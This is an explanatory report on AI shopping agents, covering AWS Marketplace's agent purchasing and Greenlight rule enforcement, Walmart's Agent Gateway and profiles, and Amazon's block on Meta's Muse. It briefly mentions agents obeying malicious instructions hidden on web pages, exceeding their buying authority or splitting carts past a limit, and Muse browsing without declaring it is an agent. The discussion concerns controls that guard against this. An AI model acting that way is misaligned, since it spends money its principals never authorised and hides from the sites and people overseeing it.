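AWS Marketplace sells software, data and professional services, many of them from other companies, and normally adds the charges to the customer's AWS bill. It had more than 30,000 listings when AWS introduced AI search there in November 2025 (AWS, 2025). Customers held over 3 million subscriptions at about that time, according to Constellation Research's *AWS Marketplace adds solutions-based offers, Agent Mode*. *AWS Marketplace Lowers Partner Fees In ‘Game-Changer’ Channel Move* (Haranas, 2026) reported that more than 99% of AWS's top customers use the marketplace.

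AI agents are among the products on sale. When AWS opened a category for agents and related tools in July 2025, it expected 50 partners, but 900 joined. A year later the category had more than 3,400 listings, according to Albertson (2026) in *Software growth*.

Amazon Business sells supplies such as printer paper, cleaning products and hand tools to organisations. In an April 2023 letter to shareholders, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said Amazon Business had roughly $35 billion in annual sales and more than six million active customers. Those figures are old and hard to compare with a count of software subscriptions.

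### What AWS released in November

Both people and agents can use the tools in the 19 November release, which cover each step of procurement. A buyer describes a project in ordinary language, and the software turns the description into a long list of requirements, then recommends a mix of products and services. A checkout assistant answers questions about price, what the licence allows and whether the buyer may need a purchase order. Other tools check the vendor's security and set up supported software after the purchase, Shao reported.

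AWS also added a category for data, which it says agents increasingly use. In Shao's example, an agent evaluating a start-up for an investor could buy funding data from Crunchbase, a company that tracks investments in start-ups.

Some of these features existed before the November 2026 release. Agent Mode, a chat tool that AWS added to the marketplace in November 2025, could already compare products side by side, start a purchase, or write a proposal for colleagues to approve. In May 2026, AWS opened a direct connection through which a company's own software could accept offers and update purchase orders (AWS, 2026). A company with enough programmers could therefore have automated some of its buying then, but the new tools remove much of the programming work.

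At its annual conference on 30 November, AWS also introduced "express checkout", which lets US customers buy some products with an email address and a credit card. *AWS Marketplace Lets AI Agents Buy Software* (Haranas, 2026) explains that the finance controllers and lawyers who sign off on software usually have no AWS account, so they had to wait for access or have the technical team approve purchases for them. Customers can now write buying policies without an account.

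### Two ways for an agent to pay

Agent Mode guides the buyer through checkout in a conversation. Julia Chen, an AWS vice president, told Haranas that it works "with a human confirmation", so it counts as checkout with approval.

The second way can be a delegated purchase. It uses x402, a payment method that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase developed for software that buys from other software. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes how it works:

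1. The agent requests something that costs money, such as a set of company records.
2. The seller's server returns the status code 402 with instructions for paying. Status codes are the short numbers that web servers send to browsers, such as the 404 for a missing page.
3. The agent's payment software follows the instructions and receives a proof of purchase.
4. The agent repeats its request with the proof, and the server releases the records.

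AWS lets companies' agents make purchases through AgentCore, its platform for running agents. At first, agents paid from digital wallets in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value follows an ordinary currency such as the dollar. The November update lets them charge marketplace products to the company's AWS bill instead, under the budgets and controls that the finance team already uses. This works only for products whose sellers have registered with the marketplace and added x402 to the product.

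A developer gives each payment session a spending limit and an expiry time. According to AWS's *Agents that transact* (2026), the payment system enforces the limit, rather than relying on the language model to follow an instruction. Fitkin, in *Prompts Don't Create Control. Systems Do*, considers this the part of the design most worth copying. An agent that misreads a price, or obeys a malicious instruction hidden on a web page, still can't spend more than the session allows. But, as with Auto Buy's target prices, limiting each session doesn't limit the total, so a company also needs a limit across sessions.

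It is less clear how an agent would buy an ordinary subscription without a person's help. Matt Yanchyshyn, the AWS vice president who runs the marketplace, told Shao that companies could let agents buy certain categories of product "100% independently". But the checkout Chen described needs a person, and x402 works only with sellers who have adopted it. Albertson reported that Yanchyshyn, in an interview published on 4 December, said only that the world was "getting pretty close" to agents making purchases. That interview may have taken place before the release.

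### An agent picks a sign-in service

Yanchyshyn gives the example of a product manager who asks an agent to build a company website. The site needs a login page, and many companies use an outside vendor such as Okta to run the sign-in. The agent can find a suitable service, but previously it might have had to wait for someone to approve the purchase, because it couldn't install and test the service without buying it.

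Under the new arrangement, the agent picks a service and starts a free trial. If the trial isn't enough, it pays for a month of pay-as-you-go service and builds a working prototype. Yanchyshyn argues that a person shouldn't have to approve this, since the product manager may not know which sign-in service to choose.

That's a fair point about the product manager, whose approval would add a delay without adding much knowledge. A security engineer might know a great deal about sign-in services, though. The first month is cheap, but the company can end up paying the same vendor for years after the prototype, because moving real customers' accounts to another service takes work and may force customers to reset their passwords.

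A sensible rule would therefore let the agent buy the service for testing with made-up accounts, and bring in a person before the first real customer signs in. Shao notes that a company can let an agent buy a tool and still require its IT team to check how the vendor handles data.

### A sample set of approval rules

The following rules and amounts are invented for illustration. A software company gives its agent these instructions:

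- The agent may spend up to $2,000 a month in total.
- It may start free trials, and it may buy developer tools or data for up to $300 per purchase and no longer than a month at a time.
- Any product that will hold customer data goes to the security team, whatever the price.
- Everything else goes to a manager, and contracts above $25,000 also go to the lawyers.

In one month, the agent tries to make these purchases in order:

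| Purchase | Price | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Free trial of a sign-in service, with made-up accounts | $0 | Passes |
| One month of the same service | $240 | Passes, leaving $1,760 |
| Survey tool that stores customers' email addresses | $90 | Stops for the security team |
| A year of the sign-in service, paid in advance | $2,400 | Stops for a manager |
| Ten sets of market data | $190 each | Nine pass; the tenth stops because only $50 is left |
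| Analytics contract | $40,000 | Stops for a manager and the lawyers |

The yearly plan costs $200 a month, which would save $480 over a year compared with paying monthly, but the rules stop it and allow the monthly plan. The company may want this while it is still testing, but someone should review the monthly subscriptions before they run for a year.

When an agent buys a pay-as-you-go product, it agrees to a rate, and the bill depends on use. If the sign-in service charges per user, an estimate of $240 could become a bill of $900 after a busy month. A spending limit applied only at purchase would not prevent this, so the company also needs a cap on use.

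Companies could already set many of these controls for human buyers. According to AWS, administrators have been able to restrict employees to a catalogue of approved products, called a private marketplace, since 2018. AWS's *Configuring organizational procurement settings* explains how to require a purchase order number before anyone subscribes. AWS's *Governance* describes how administrators of storefronts that other companies build on AWS Marketplace can sort buyers into groups and automatically approve requests from some groups, such as engineers with company email addresses. A company could start by giving its agent a small spending limit, as it might for a new employee.

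### Greenlight and spending

The survey tool in the example stops only if the agent or another program detects that it will store customer data. On 1 December, AWS introduced Greenlight, a service that keeps agents within a company's rules. It was still in preview, a trial stage before general release.

A company writes its rules in plain language, or Greenlight drafts them from the company's procedures and its agents' past actions. Greenlight translates the rules into mathematical logic and checks them for gaps and conflicts, including combinations of permissions that could allow something unintended. For example, an agent might be allowed to buy anything under its spending limit and also to change that limit. Once the company approves the rules, Greenlight enforces them outside the agent, which can't see or change them. Greenlight blocks forbidden actions before they run, according to *AWS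 Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026).

*AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports a calculation that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, used to make the case for this. He estimated that an agent with an error rate of 0.1% that repeats its loop 1,000 times has about a 35% chance of getting everything right. The exact figure is nearer 37% (0.999^1,000). The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that one error ruins the task.

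Most purchases take far fewer steps. At the same error rate, an agent that needs 30 steps to buy a subscription would succeed about 97% of the time, so a company whose agents make 1,000 purchases a year would have errors in about 30 of them.

Neither Millward nor Mzekandaba gives an example of a purchase limit in Greenlight. But Greenlight can apply its rules through AgentCore, and AWS's example code for AgentCore includes limits on amounts. One rule allows certain users to transfer less than $10,000. Another rule should refuse a $750 refund in a test. A rule that stops any purchase above $300 would have the same form.

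Limits like these suit Greenlight well because the amount is a number in the agent's request, which a program can check with certainty. The program can't prove that the agent picked a good sign-in service or that the company needed one. A rule that AgentCore enforces also probably wouldn't stop an agent from buying on another website with an employee's credit card.

Greenlight could reduce the number of purchases that wait for a person's approval. Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that many businesses have someone review an agent's critical decisions, which many users feel defeats the purpose of automation. With a firm limit of $300, a company might accept the remaining risk on small orders without reviewing each one. Faisal (2026) reports in *AWS re:Invent* that AWS announced spending caps at the same conference for Bedrock, its service for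 running AI models. Those caps appear to limit what agents cost to run, so a company would still need a separate limit on the agents' purchases.

### Checking a vendor's security

AWS is working with Drata and Vanta on the security review. Their software collects and shares evidence that a business meets security standards, and buyers can use it to check vendors' security records inside AWS Marketplace.

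Adam Markowitz, Drata's chief executive, told Shao that a single review can involve checking a vendor against 50 to 60 requirements, such as encrypting stored data. A company might distil these from a 100-line questionnaire. The list is growing because nearly every vendor now uses AI, and security teams have new questions about it. Doing a review by hand takes weeks of emails and spreadsheets.

Drata's agent checks the documents a vendor shares against each requirement in turn. These documents may include a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses the vendor's security controls. The agent quotes the passage that supports each conclusion, and a human reviewer can check the quotation. Markowitz says this cuts the work from weeks to minutes.

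The quotations are a useful safeguard because an invented passage would be easy to spot, and checking 55 requirements at two minutes each would take under two hours. Omissions are harder to notice. An auditor may write on one page that the vendor encrypts its data and on another that some backups were not encrypted. If the agent quoted only the first page, the quotation would be accurate but the conclusion would be wrong. The agent also relies on the vendor's documents, so it can't detect a weakness that neither the vendor nor its auditor recorded.

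### Is approval really the bottleneck?

Yanchyshyn's main argument for letting agents buy is speed. AI tools can change from one week to the next, and companies "can't wait three months to get access to the latest one". Yanchyshyn says purchases take months because they must clear security reviews, legal checks and budget approvals.

An agent with its own budget removes only some of that wait. In June 2026, G2, a site where people review business software, asked buyers what caused the most delay after they had chosen a vendor. Shao reported that 39% named IT security reviews.

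AWS's own figures also suggest that security review delays purchases more than getting a manager's consent does. Chen told Haranas that a review typically takes eight to ten weeks. If both executives had the same kind of purchase in mind and the steps ran one after another, the review would account for roughly 60% to 75% of Yanchyshyn's three-month wait. Cutting the review to a few days would therefore save most of the time on such a purchase, while letting an agent skip the manager would save little.

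For small trials, approval could well be the main delay. An agent might build a prototype in an afternoon and then wait two days for someone to approve a $40 subscription. If the prototype contains no real customer data, a security team may have little to check.

Chen also said that buyers report finding products 70% faster and spending 60% less time on procurement with AWS Marketplace. Those figures cover the whole marketplace, so they don't show how much time agents save. AWS's marketing chief, Julia White, was more cautious about agents in general. Customers who had added them to existing processes had seen some improvement but nothing dramatic, according to *AWS re:Invent 2026* (Millward, 2026). White was encouraging companies to redesign those processes with help from AWS's partners, which would bring the partners business.

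AWS earns fees from marketplace sales, so it benefits when companies buy more quickly, but some of the delay in buying protects the customer. Redress Compliance's *Why AWS Marketplace Is Now a Strategic Procurement Decision* warns that easy purchasing already lets departments adopt software without approval from IT or security. Agents could make this worse. If 20 teams each let an agent choose a sign-in service, the company might pay for five different ones and have its users' accounts spread across them.

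### Which purchases will keep a human?

Bill Fitzgerald, a Vanta vice president, expects agents to make more of the small purchases that companies repeat in large numbers. For deals of $1 million or more, Fitzgerald told Shao, "you're always going to have a human in the loop."

The prediction is reasonable for the next few years, though "always" may be too strong. The buyer and seller of a large contract negotiate the price, the support and what happens if the service fails. A few hours of a manager's time add almost nothing to the cost of a $5 million contract, but would cost more than many small subscriptions. Executives will also want to know who agreed to the deal if it goes badly. Yanchyshyn says the buyer is responsible for setting the limits.

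Purchases between a few hundred dollars and $1 million are less settled. Part of the seller's work on these deals is already automated through Express Private Offers. The seller sets its discounts and conditions in advance, and AWS uses them to generate an offer for a particular customer. Yanchyshyn told CIOL that this frees sales teams for large, complex deals. Techaisle notes that a buyer can accept such an offer without anyone negotiating it. If the buyer also uses an agent, a company could sign a mid-sized contract that no person on either side had read. A cautious company could let the agent prepare the contract and have a person accept it.

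### What Amazon Business does

Amazon Business gives companies similar controls for ordinary goods, but they are designed for human buyers. With Guided Buying, an administrator sets policies that steer employees towards particular products and sellers, as Amazon Business' *Buying Policies and Approvals* explains. The administrator can also block some kinds of product.

A second tool, Approvals, sends orders to one or more people for review. A company can limit this to orders above a set dollar amount, according to Amazon Business' *Spend insights*. The approver gets a notification and can edit the order before accepting it. An office manager could then order $60 of printer paper without review but would need a supervisor's approval for a $900 order.

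Both tools apply rules that a person has written to guide and check the buyer, but they don't choose products or place orders. It is unclear whether any of Amazon Business's AI tools can complete a purchase unassisted.

Office supplies would in some ways be easier for an agent to buy than software. Printer paper needs no security review, its price doesn't depend on how much the office prints, and the company can usually return it if the agent orders the wrong kind. The agent would still need data on how much paper the office has left.

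## How can an outside agent buy from Walmart?

An outside agent can buy through Walmart's Agent Gateway, a direct connection for other companies' software. Walmart has to admit the agent first, and the customer has to link it to a Walmart account. Meta's Muse became the first agent to use the Gateway in the week of Black Friday 2026.

The arrangement Walmart announced on 21 October consists of the Gateway, the Agent Profiles and terms for what agents may do on the Walmart and Sam's Club sites. According to KSL, any Walmart account holder can use the tools without paying for Walmart+, the company's membership programme. MediaPost's *Walmart Defines Agent Shopping In Move Toward AI-Driven Retail* (2026) reported that the tools also cover Walmart's marketplace, where other merchants sell through its site.

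### What is wrong with using the customer's login?

Walmart named two problems with how agents shop now. One is that an agent signs in with the customer's username and password, so its orders and the customer's appear together. A household then can't tell from its order history whether a person or the agent chose an item (Rijo, 2026, *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits*).

An agent that logs in with the customer's password also gets more access than it needs to buy paper towels. It could read old orders or change the delivery address, and the customer would usually have to change the password to end that access.

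The browser route is also slow and error-prone. Checkout is the worst place for an agent to get stuck, because an agent that never receives the confirmation page might place the order again.

Agent Profiles solve the login problem only for agents that use the Gateway. Walmart creates a profile the first time an agent shops through the Gateway, so an agent that clicks through the web pages presumably has no profile, and its orders still mix with the customer's.

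### Linking an agent, step by step

Walmart described the process in October and published instructions for Muse in November. KBY Technologies' *Walmart Meta Muse AI Shopping* relays those instructions from the technology news site The Verge. Together, the two accounts give this sequence:

1. **Start in the agent's app.** The customer tells the agent what they need, such as a deal on a television.
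2. **Sign in at Walmart.** The agent sends the customer to Walmart to sign in and then back to the conversation.
3. **Search.** The agent passes the request to Walmart, which returns matching products and helps to build the cart, according to Сизов (2026), in *ШІ агент Muse взявся обслуговувати Чорну п'ятницю Walmart*.
4. **Set permissions.** The first time the customer adds something to the cart, they set up the Agent Profile, including any spending limit.
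5. **Order.** The customer pays inside the conversation with a card already saved in the Walmart account. If the customer has set a spending limit, the agent can place smaller orders without asking.
6. **Review or revoke.** The customer can see the agent's orders separately from their own and delete the profile at any time.

Approved agents can also track deliveries, Huxiu's *AI代购这扇门，亚马逊关门沃尔玛开* (2026) reports, so a customer could ask Muse when the television will arrive.

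Because the customer signs in at Walmart, the agent doesn't need the password. Websites that work this way commonly give the outside program a digital key with limited powers, which the site can cancel without changing the password. Walmart probably does something similar, since customers can remove one agent and keep using their accounts. Removing an agent presumably doesn't cancel orders it has already placed, so it makes sense to check its recent orders first.

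### What can the agent see?

Walmart limits what it passes to the agent, but it has no control over what the customer tells the agent directly.

| Information | Can the agent see it? |
|---|---|
| The customer's conversation with the agent | Yes |
| Products and prices that Walmart returns | Yes |
| Delivery status of its orders | Yes |
| Payment card numbers | No |
| The customer's past purchases at Walmart | No |

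Agents also cannot add or switch payment cards. Otherwise, an agent with a stolen card number could bypass the customer's controls by adding the card to the account and buying things with it.

An outside agent can find suitable products without seeing the customer's purchase history because Walmart's own software does that part of the search. According to KBY Technologies, Muse finds and buys deals through Sparky. When a customer asks Muse for coffee, Muse passes on the request. Walmart's systems can check which coffee the household usually buys, and Muse receives only the resulting products.

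The agent may still be able to infer a household's usual brand when Walmart returns it as a result. After a year of weekly grocery orders, the agent could have a good record of what the family eats without opening the purchase history.

This division of labour also gives Walmart a lot of influence over the purchase. *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* (Manic, 2026) points out that Walmart decides which products Muse can choose from, and that neither shoppers nor sellers can see how Walmart ranks them.

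The agent's own privacy policy applies to whatever the agent receives, so Meta's policy covers what a customer tells Muse. AiSeek's *Walmart opens Black Friday shopping through Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) reports Meta's assurance that each user's Muse runs in a separate virtual machine, a walled-off computer simulated in software, and that Meta doesn't share that machine with its advertising system. Customers have no easy way to check this. Someone who tells Muse about a medical condition while shopping for vitamins is relying on Meta to protect that information, whatever Walmart's rules are.

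### The terms for agents

Under Walmart's terms, an agent may use only the information that it needs for the task and the customer has allowed it to use. It must not do more than the customer intends. Walmart will block agents from its site if they break the terms.

Walmart can enforce some of these rules much more easily than others. It can keep card numbers from agents by never sending them. But it can't easily tell whether an agent has done what the shopper intended, because it may see only the order and not the shopper's conversation with the agent. If a shopper asks for one pack of batteries and the agent orders four, the order looks normal to Walmart. It would probably learn of the mistake only when the customer complained or returned the extra packs.

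Blocking an agent punishes the company that runs it but doesn't undo a bad purchase. Walmart says its normal returns process applies even when an agent doesn't act as intended, but that doesn't settle who pays for a disputed order.

Agents and people pay the same prices, so an agent can't get its user a special discount.

### The two approval models

By default, customers approve every purchase, but they can instead let the agent buy within a spending limit. Rijo notes that Walmart's $50, $100 and $200 limits are examples, not fixed tiers.

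If the agent has to ask for approval before it buys, the customer can catch a wrong size or an overpriced brand. This works only if they read the details, and someone who gets five requests a day may soon start approving them without looking.

Customers pay inside the conversation with Muse, so the request for their approval probably appears there too. If Muse summarised the order incorrectly, the customer could approve something different from what Walmart received. A confirmation sent directly by Walmart would avoid this. The terms allow Walmart to ask for extra approval, but it is unclear how often it does.

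With a spending limit, the customer saves time but gives up that check on orders under the limit. KBY Technologies worries most about limits that customers set once and forget. For example, a customer might set a $200 limit for Christmas shopping and still have it in March.

A spending limit also controls only the amount. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that an agent can stay within a company card's limit and still exceed its authority to buy. Similarly, if a parent sets a $50 limit with groceries in mind, the agent could still buy a $45 video game. Companies that use AWS Marketplace can restrict their agents to certain product categories, but the reports on Agent Profiles describe no such setting.

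### What does a $100 limit cover?

Walmart didn't specify in its October announcement whether a spending limit applies per order, per day or per month, according to Rijo. Suppose a customer sets a $100 limit and the agent tries to place three $60 orders, two on Friday 27 November and one on Saturday 28 November. A per-order limit would allow all three orders, a daily limit would allow one each day, and a monthly limit would allow only one in total.

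| If the limit applies | Orders the agent can place alone | Total | Most it could spend in a 30-day month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per order | All three | $180 | No maximum |
| Per day | The first on Friday and the one on Saturday | $120 | $3,000 |
| Per month | Only the first | $60 | $100 |

A limit per order would protect the customer from one expensive mistake but not from many cheaper ones. If the agent lost its connection and placed the same $60 order twice, both orders would go through. The agent could also get past the limit by accident if it split a $180 cart, which would need approval, into three $60 orders because the goods were arriving on different days.

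A monthly limit protects best against repeated mistakes, but it may be too low to be useful. A family that spends $150 a week on groceries would use up a $100 monthly limit on the first shop. It would need a limit of about $650 a month, all of which the agent could spend on one wrong order. A customer who wants the agent to do the regular shopping would ideally have two limits, such as $150 per order and $650 per month.

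Walmart's comparison with an extra cardholder on a credit card suggests that the limit is monthly, because a cardholder's limit usually applies to total spending in a billing period. But Walmart may have meant only that the customer sets the limit and can track the spending.

The November launch doesn't appear to have settled how spending limits work. KBY Technologies relays instructions for customers to set a limit, but the instructions don't specify the period it covers. It is also unclear whether tax and delivery count towards the limit. With 8% sales tax, a $95 coffee maker would cost $102.60, which would exceed a $100 limit if tax counts.

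The screen where customers choose the limit may show the period it covers. If it doesn't, the safest assumption is that the limit applies to each order and that the agent can place any number of orders. A cautious customer could require approval for every purchase at first, or set a low limit and check the order history after a few days.

### Did the profiles launch in November?

Walmart promised Agent Profiles within a month of 21 October, and they arrived a few days late, on 23 or 24 November depending on the report. According to KBY Technologies, Walmart first told The Verge that the Gateway launch would slip to 24 November, then said it would go ahead on 23 November after all. Targeted News Service reproduces the opening of Walmart's press release, which is dated 24 November and says customers can shop with Muse "starting today".

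Muse was the only agent Walmart confirmed at the launch, but the company said other agents and apps would follow. Walmart already had separate agreements to sell through ChatGPT and Gemini, so customers may be able to buy its goods there without the Gateway or an Agent Profile.

The Gateway is still invitation-only. Companies that build agents can request access on Walmart's website, and Сизов reports that Walmart plans to admit more of them. The announcements described in these reports don't list the admitted agents, and it is unclear how Walmart chooses among applicants.

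Walmart says that customers can shop through the apps and agents they choose, but because of the invitation requirement, they can currently do so with these controls only through Muse. Starting with one agent does make faults easier to find, particularly in a week when stores are so busy.

### Buying Black Friday deals through Muse

Muse customers could use the connection to Walmart from three or four days before Black Friday (27 November). Walmart presented it as a way to find and buy products in "one experience", according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026). Customers could ask Muse to compare products or find which deals Walmart could deliver. After signing in and setting up a profile, they could pay in the conversation.

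People had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times by 21 October, according to a Sensor Tower analysis reported by The Straits Times. Downloads don't show how many people use Muse or have linked it to Walmart. Meta offers Muse in the United States and Canada, but KBY Technologies describes the Walmart connection as a US service, so Canadian users may not have been able to use it.

Walmart's example limits don't fit its example purchase very well. Many televisions cost more than $200 even on sale, so a customer shopping for one would probably have to approve the order or set a much higher limit. The limits make more sense for a toy or a week's groceries.

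Requiring approval can also make a customer miss a Black Friday deal, because a popular item can sell out while the request is waiting on the customer's phone. This is a reason to let the agent buy within a limit without asking. KBY Technologies recommends keeping approvals on because fake deals are everywhere at that time of year. That argument is stronger for an agent that searches the whole web than for one that buys from Walmart through the Gateway, although other companies also sell on Walmart's marketplace. A better reason to keep approvals on is that a real discount can still be a poor purchase. For example, an agent that looks for the biggest price cut might pick a television that is too large for the room.

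David Bellinger, an analyst at the investment bank Mizuho, called buying through agents "experimental" in October but thought Walmart's tools would give people more confidence in it. KBY Technologies, which hadn't tried the service, called the design sensible and wanted Walmart to publish figures on how often agents make mistakes. Such figures would be most useful if they separated orders that customers approved from orders that agents placed alone, because customers may catch many errors before approving an order.

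## Why do some retailers admit outside agents and others block them?

Amazon blocks outside agents, which it says put customers' security and privacy at risk. Walmart and Best Buy let Meta's Muse in, and Home Depot is willing to admit agents that identify themselves. Much of the difference is probably commercial. Advertising brings in nearly 10% of Amazon's revenue and a far smaller share of Walmart's. In November, Amazon was negotiating with Meta about ending its block on Muse.

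### Which companies let agents in?

These were the policies of five large companies as of early December 2026:

| Company | Policy on outside agents | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Blocks them | Wants a better experience for shoppers and a "fair exchange of value" |
| Walmart | Admits those it has approved | Agents must follow Walmart's terms and the customer's permissions |
| Home Depot | Willing to admit them | Agents must identify themselves and their customer |
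| Best Buy | Works with Muse | Not reported |
| Shopify | Welcomes them | Not reported |

Meta had signed up Shopify, Walmart and Best Buy as partners for Muse by late October, according to *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'* (Herrera, 2026). Shopify is a software provider rather than a retailer. Many merchants use its software to run their own online shops, and it is unclear whether each of them can block agents.

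Home Depot's chief information officer, Angie Brown, set out the chain's condition for admitting outside agents, and PYMNTS reported that Home Depot was discussing with Meta how Muse should meet it. A store that knows both the agent and the customer can match an order to an account and knows which company to contact when an agent goes wrong.

Walmart's and Amazon's policies are more similar than they appear. Muse was the only agent Walmart had confirmed for its Gateway at the November launch, and Walmart says it will block any agent that breaks its terms. Modern Retail (2026) reported that Amazon was blocking many bots in May, but Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had said several times by then that the company expected to work with outside agents eventually.

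### How Amazon came to block Muse

Amazon was resisting outside agents before Meta launched Muse on 8 September. In November 2025, for example, it sued Perplexity over the Comet browser.

Amazon asked Meta to leave its store out of Muse, and Meta declined. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported the block on 20 September, less than two weeks after the launch. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. According to *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers* (Sunil, 2026), Amazon complained that Meta had no permission to send Muse to its site and that the agent didn't identify itself while browsing.

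Amazon has also moved to restrict agents from Google and OpenAI, The Straits Times reported. Amazon says it applies the same policy to every outside agent. Some people who tried to shop on Amazon with OpenAI's Dots or another agent, Instinct, had problems, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home.

### How does a block work?

A retailer that wants to block outside agents usually starts with its conditions of use, the contract that customers accept when they open an account. A ban on unauthorised agents in that contract gives the retailer grounds to close an account or go to court, but it doesn't itself prevent an agent from using the site.

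The retailer can also show a notice. When Muse tries to shop at Amazon, the site displays a pop-up stating that the agent is not authorised to use it, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Without the notice, customers might think that Muse had broken down.

To enforce the ban, the retailer has to recognise automated visits and refuse them. Websites commonly check the name a program gives for itself, the network it connects from, and how quickly and regularly it requests pages. The site may then withhold the page or ask the visitor to prove they are human. It is unclear which of these signs Amazon uses to recognise Muse.

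Systems that detect bots make mistakes. A person who opens many pages quickly, or uses software that reads pages aloud, can look like a program. Agents that identify themselves make it easier to tell programs from people, which spares human customers some bot checks.

A company has little reason to have its agent identify itself to a retailer that refuses all agents, because that would only make the agent easier to block. Home Depot's policy encourages companies to identify their agents, since an agent that gives its name can shop there.

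Customers can still buy a product themselves when a retailer blocks their agent, so a block may do more harm to price comparisons than to purchases. Someone who asks Muse for the cheapest pushchair may get an answer that leaves out Amazon, the largest online retailer in the United States, and Amazon may lose the sale without knowing that anyone was looking.

### Are Amazon's stated reasons convincing?

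Amazon says that Muse captured customers' login details. Meta says Muse has no direct access to passwords because a separate secure system stores them and keeps them from the AI. Both accounts could be true, although TechSpot considers them partly contradictory. Meta is describing what the language model can access, while Amazon may be objecting that Meta holds the passwords at all. A break-in at Meta could expose Amazon accounts even if the model had never read a password.

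A small test supports Amazon's complaint that Muse doesn't announce itself. Tom Loosemore runs a website where people can look up when British councils collect the bins. The site also offers two direct connections for software, including an MCP server of the kind Walmart's Gateway uses. In *Does Meta’s Muse AI Agent try to pretend it’s human?*, Loosemore (2026) reports that a friend in the United States asked Muse to look up a collection date. Muse navigated the web pages as a person would and didn't declare that it was an agent.

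The test shows that an agent won't necessarily use a direct connection that a site has built, though one lookup on a bin-collection site doesn't show how Muse behaves in shops. A retailer that wants to keep agents off its web pages may need to block them or reach an agreement with the companies that run them.

Loosemore was writing about principles that several large banks had published for purchases made through agents. The first principle is that everyone involved in a purchase should know when an agent is helping to make it, and for whom. Banks have an interest in this because they handle customers' payment disputes.

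Jassy has criticized the quality of AI shopping tools. Months before Muse launched, he told The Information at the World Economic Forum in Davos that many of them got product information or prices wrong. In October, he told analysts that shopping through outside agents was "still not great, nor more convenient" than going to the retailer directly, and that few customers were doing much of it.

Quality is a weaker reason to block agents than the other two. If an agent is slow and inconvenient, customers can stop using it. Wrong prices are a better reason, because a customer who expected to pay $30 and is charged $40 may blame Amazon.

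All three complaints are mainly about agents that use a browser. A direct connection like Walmart's Gateway avoids most of them. So Amazon's reasons justify blocking unannounced agents from its web pages, but they don't explain why it offers shoppers' agents no other way to connect.

Technical difficulty is unlikely to be the reason, since AWS already lets companies' software buy through a direct connection. On 23 September, days after the block on Muse, Amazon announced a plugin that brings its assistant for merchants into outside AI tools, including, in a trial version, Anthropic's Claude (Westmoreland, 2026, *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant*). A merchant who manages stock through Claude still sells on Amazon and may still advertise there, whereas a shopper who buys through Muse may never see the advertisements.

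### Should the customer decide?

One argument against the block is that the customer chose the agent. Customers may type an order into Amazon's site themselves or ask a relative to do it. On this view, software that types the same order at the customer's request is just another tool, like a browser that fills in an address.

Jassy disagrees, and said in November that every retailer should have the right to decide how it deals with agents. An Amazon spokesman told Forbes that outside shopping apps should be open about what they are and accept a company's refusal to take part, TechSpot reported. The principle is reasonable, but Amazon's Buy for Me listed products from merchants who never agreed to take part.

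The comparison with a relative also has limits. A relative's mistakes affect one household, but Muse shops for so many people that a fault in how it reads delivery dates could produce thousands of wrong orders in a day. That is a good reason for a retailer to set rules for agents and to be able to suspend one, but a weaker reason to refuse them all.

Meta has been conciliatory in public. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that not everyone wants to be an early adopter and that Meta would work with companies on terms that suited them.

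### How much advertising revenue is at stake?

Merchants pay Amazon to show their products prominently in its store. The ads work because people look through the results, but an agent could in theory read 40 listings, ignore the "sponsored" labels and return the one that best fits the request.

Amazon took in $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025 (Herrera, *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*, 2026) and $78 billion over the latest 12 months it had reported (Radar Digital, *Amazon and Meta negotiate unblocking of the Muse AI agent*, 2026).

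Walmart reported about $4.4 billion of advertising revenue for the year to January 2025, roughly 0.6% of its total revenue of about $681 billion. The advertising business has been growing quickly, but even if it had doubled since then, it would still be only a little over 1% of Walmart's revenue.

These figures fit the commercial explanation, since Amazon has far more advertising revenue to lose, both in dollars and as a share of its business. Shopify fits too, because it earns money mainly from merchants' subscriptions and payment processing, so it can profit from a sale whether a person or an agent places the order.

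Advertising makes up a larger share of Walmart's profit than of its revenue, though, because selling an ad costs much less than buying, storing and delivering groceries. Walmart therefore also risks losing ad profit when it admits outside agents, but it has kept control of the results that Muse receives. It could include paid placements among them, although it is unclear whether it does.

Amazon's potential loss depends on how many people shop through agents. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that agents could handle 10% to 20% of US online spending by 2030, Herrera reported. If the same share of Amazon's advertising disappeared, the company would lose $7.8 billion to $15.6 billion a year, based on its current advertising revenue. This is close to a worst case because it assumes that all the agents belong to other companies and that none of them ever shows an Amazon ad.

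Amazon's results so far don't settle the question. Advertising revenue grew 11% in the third quarter, less than analysts had forecast, and Jassy said outside agents were not the cause (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*). That is easy to believe about Muse, because it could shop at Amazon for less than two weeks of the 13-week quarter.

Jassy expected growth to return to the high teens in the holiday quarter. Amazon was still blocking Muse when the holiday season began, so a return to that rate wouldn't show that Muse is harmless to advertising.

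### The customer relationship

People familiar with the talks told Herrera that Amazon's executives also worry agents will weaken the company's relationship with its customers. A person who browses an online shop leaves a record of what they searched for, which products they compared and what they nearly bought. When an agent does the browsing, the retailer may see only one request and one order. It also has fewer chances to suggest related products, such as batteries for a toy.

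Over time, customers might start every purchase in Muse and stop caring which shop fills the order. Amazon would then have to compete for each sale on price and delivery. This threatens Amazon more than its rivals, because many shoppers now go to Amazon first. An agent that compares several shops may bring Walmart customers who would otherwise have gone straight to Amazon. Walmart hasn't given this as a reason for admitting outside agents, but it is probably part of the appeal.

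Jassy expects people to shop mainly through the agent of a retailer they already like. In his example, a customer asks the shop's app for their usual deodorant, and the app already has their past orders, address and payment details. This is convenient for repeat purchases but matters less to someone buying their first pushchair, who may want to compare several shops.

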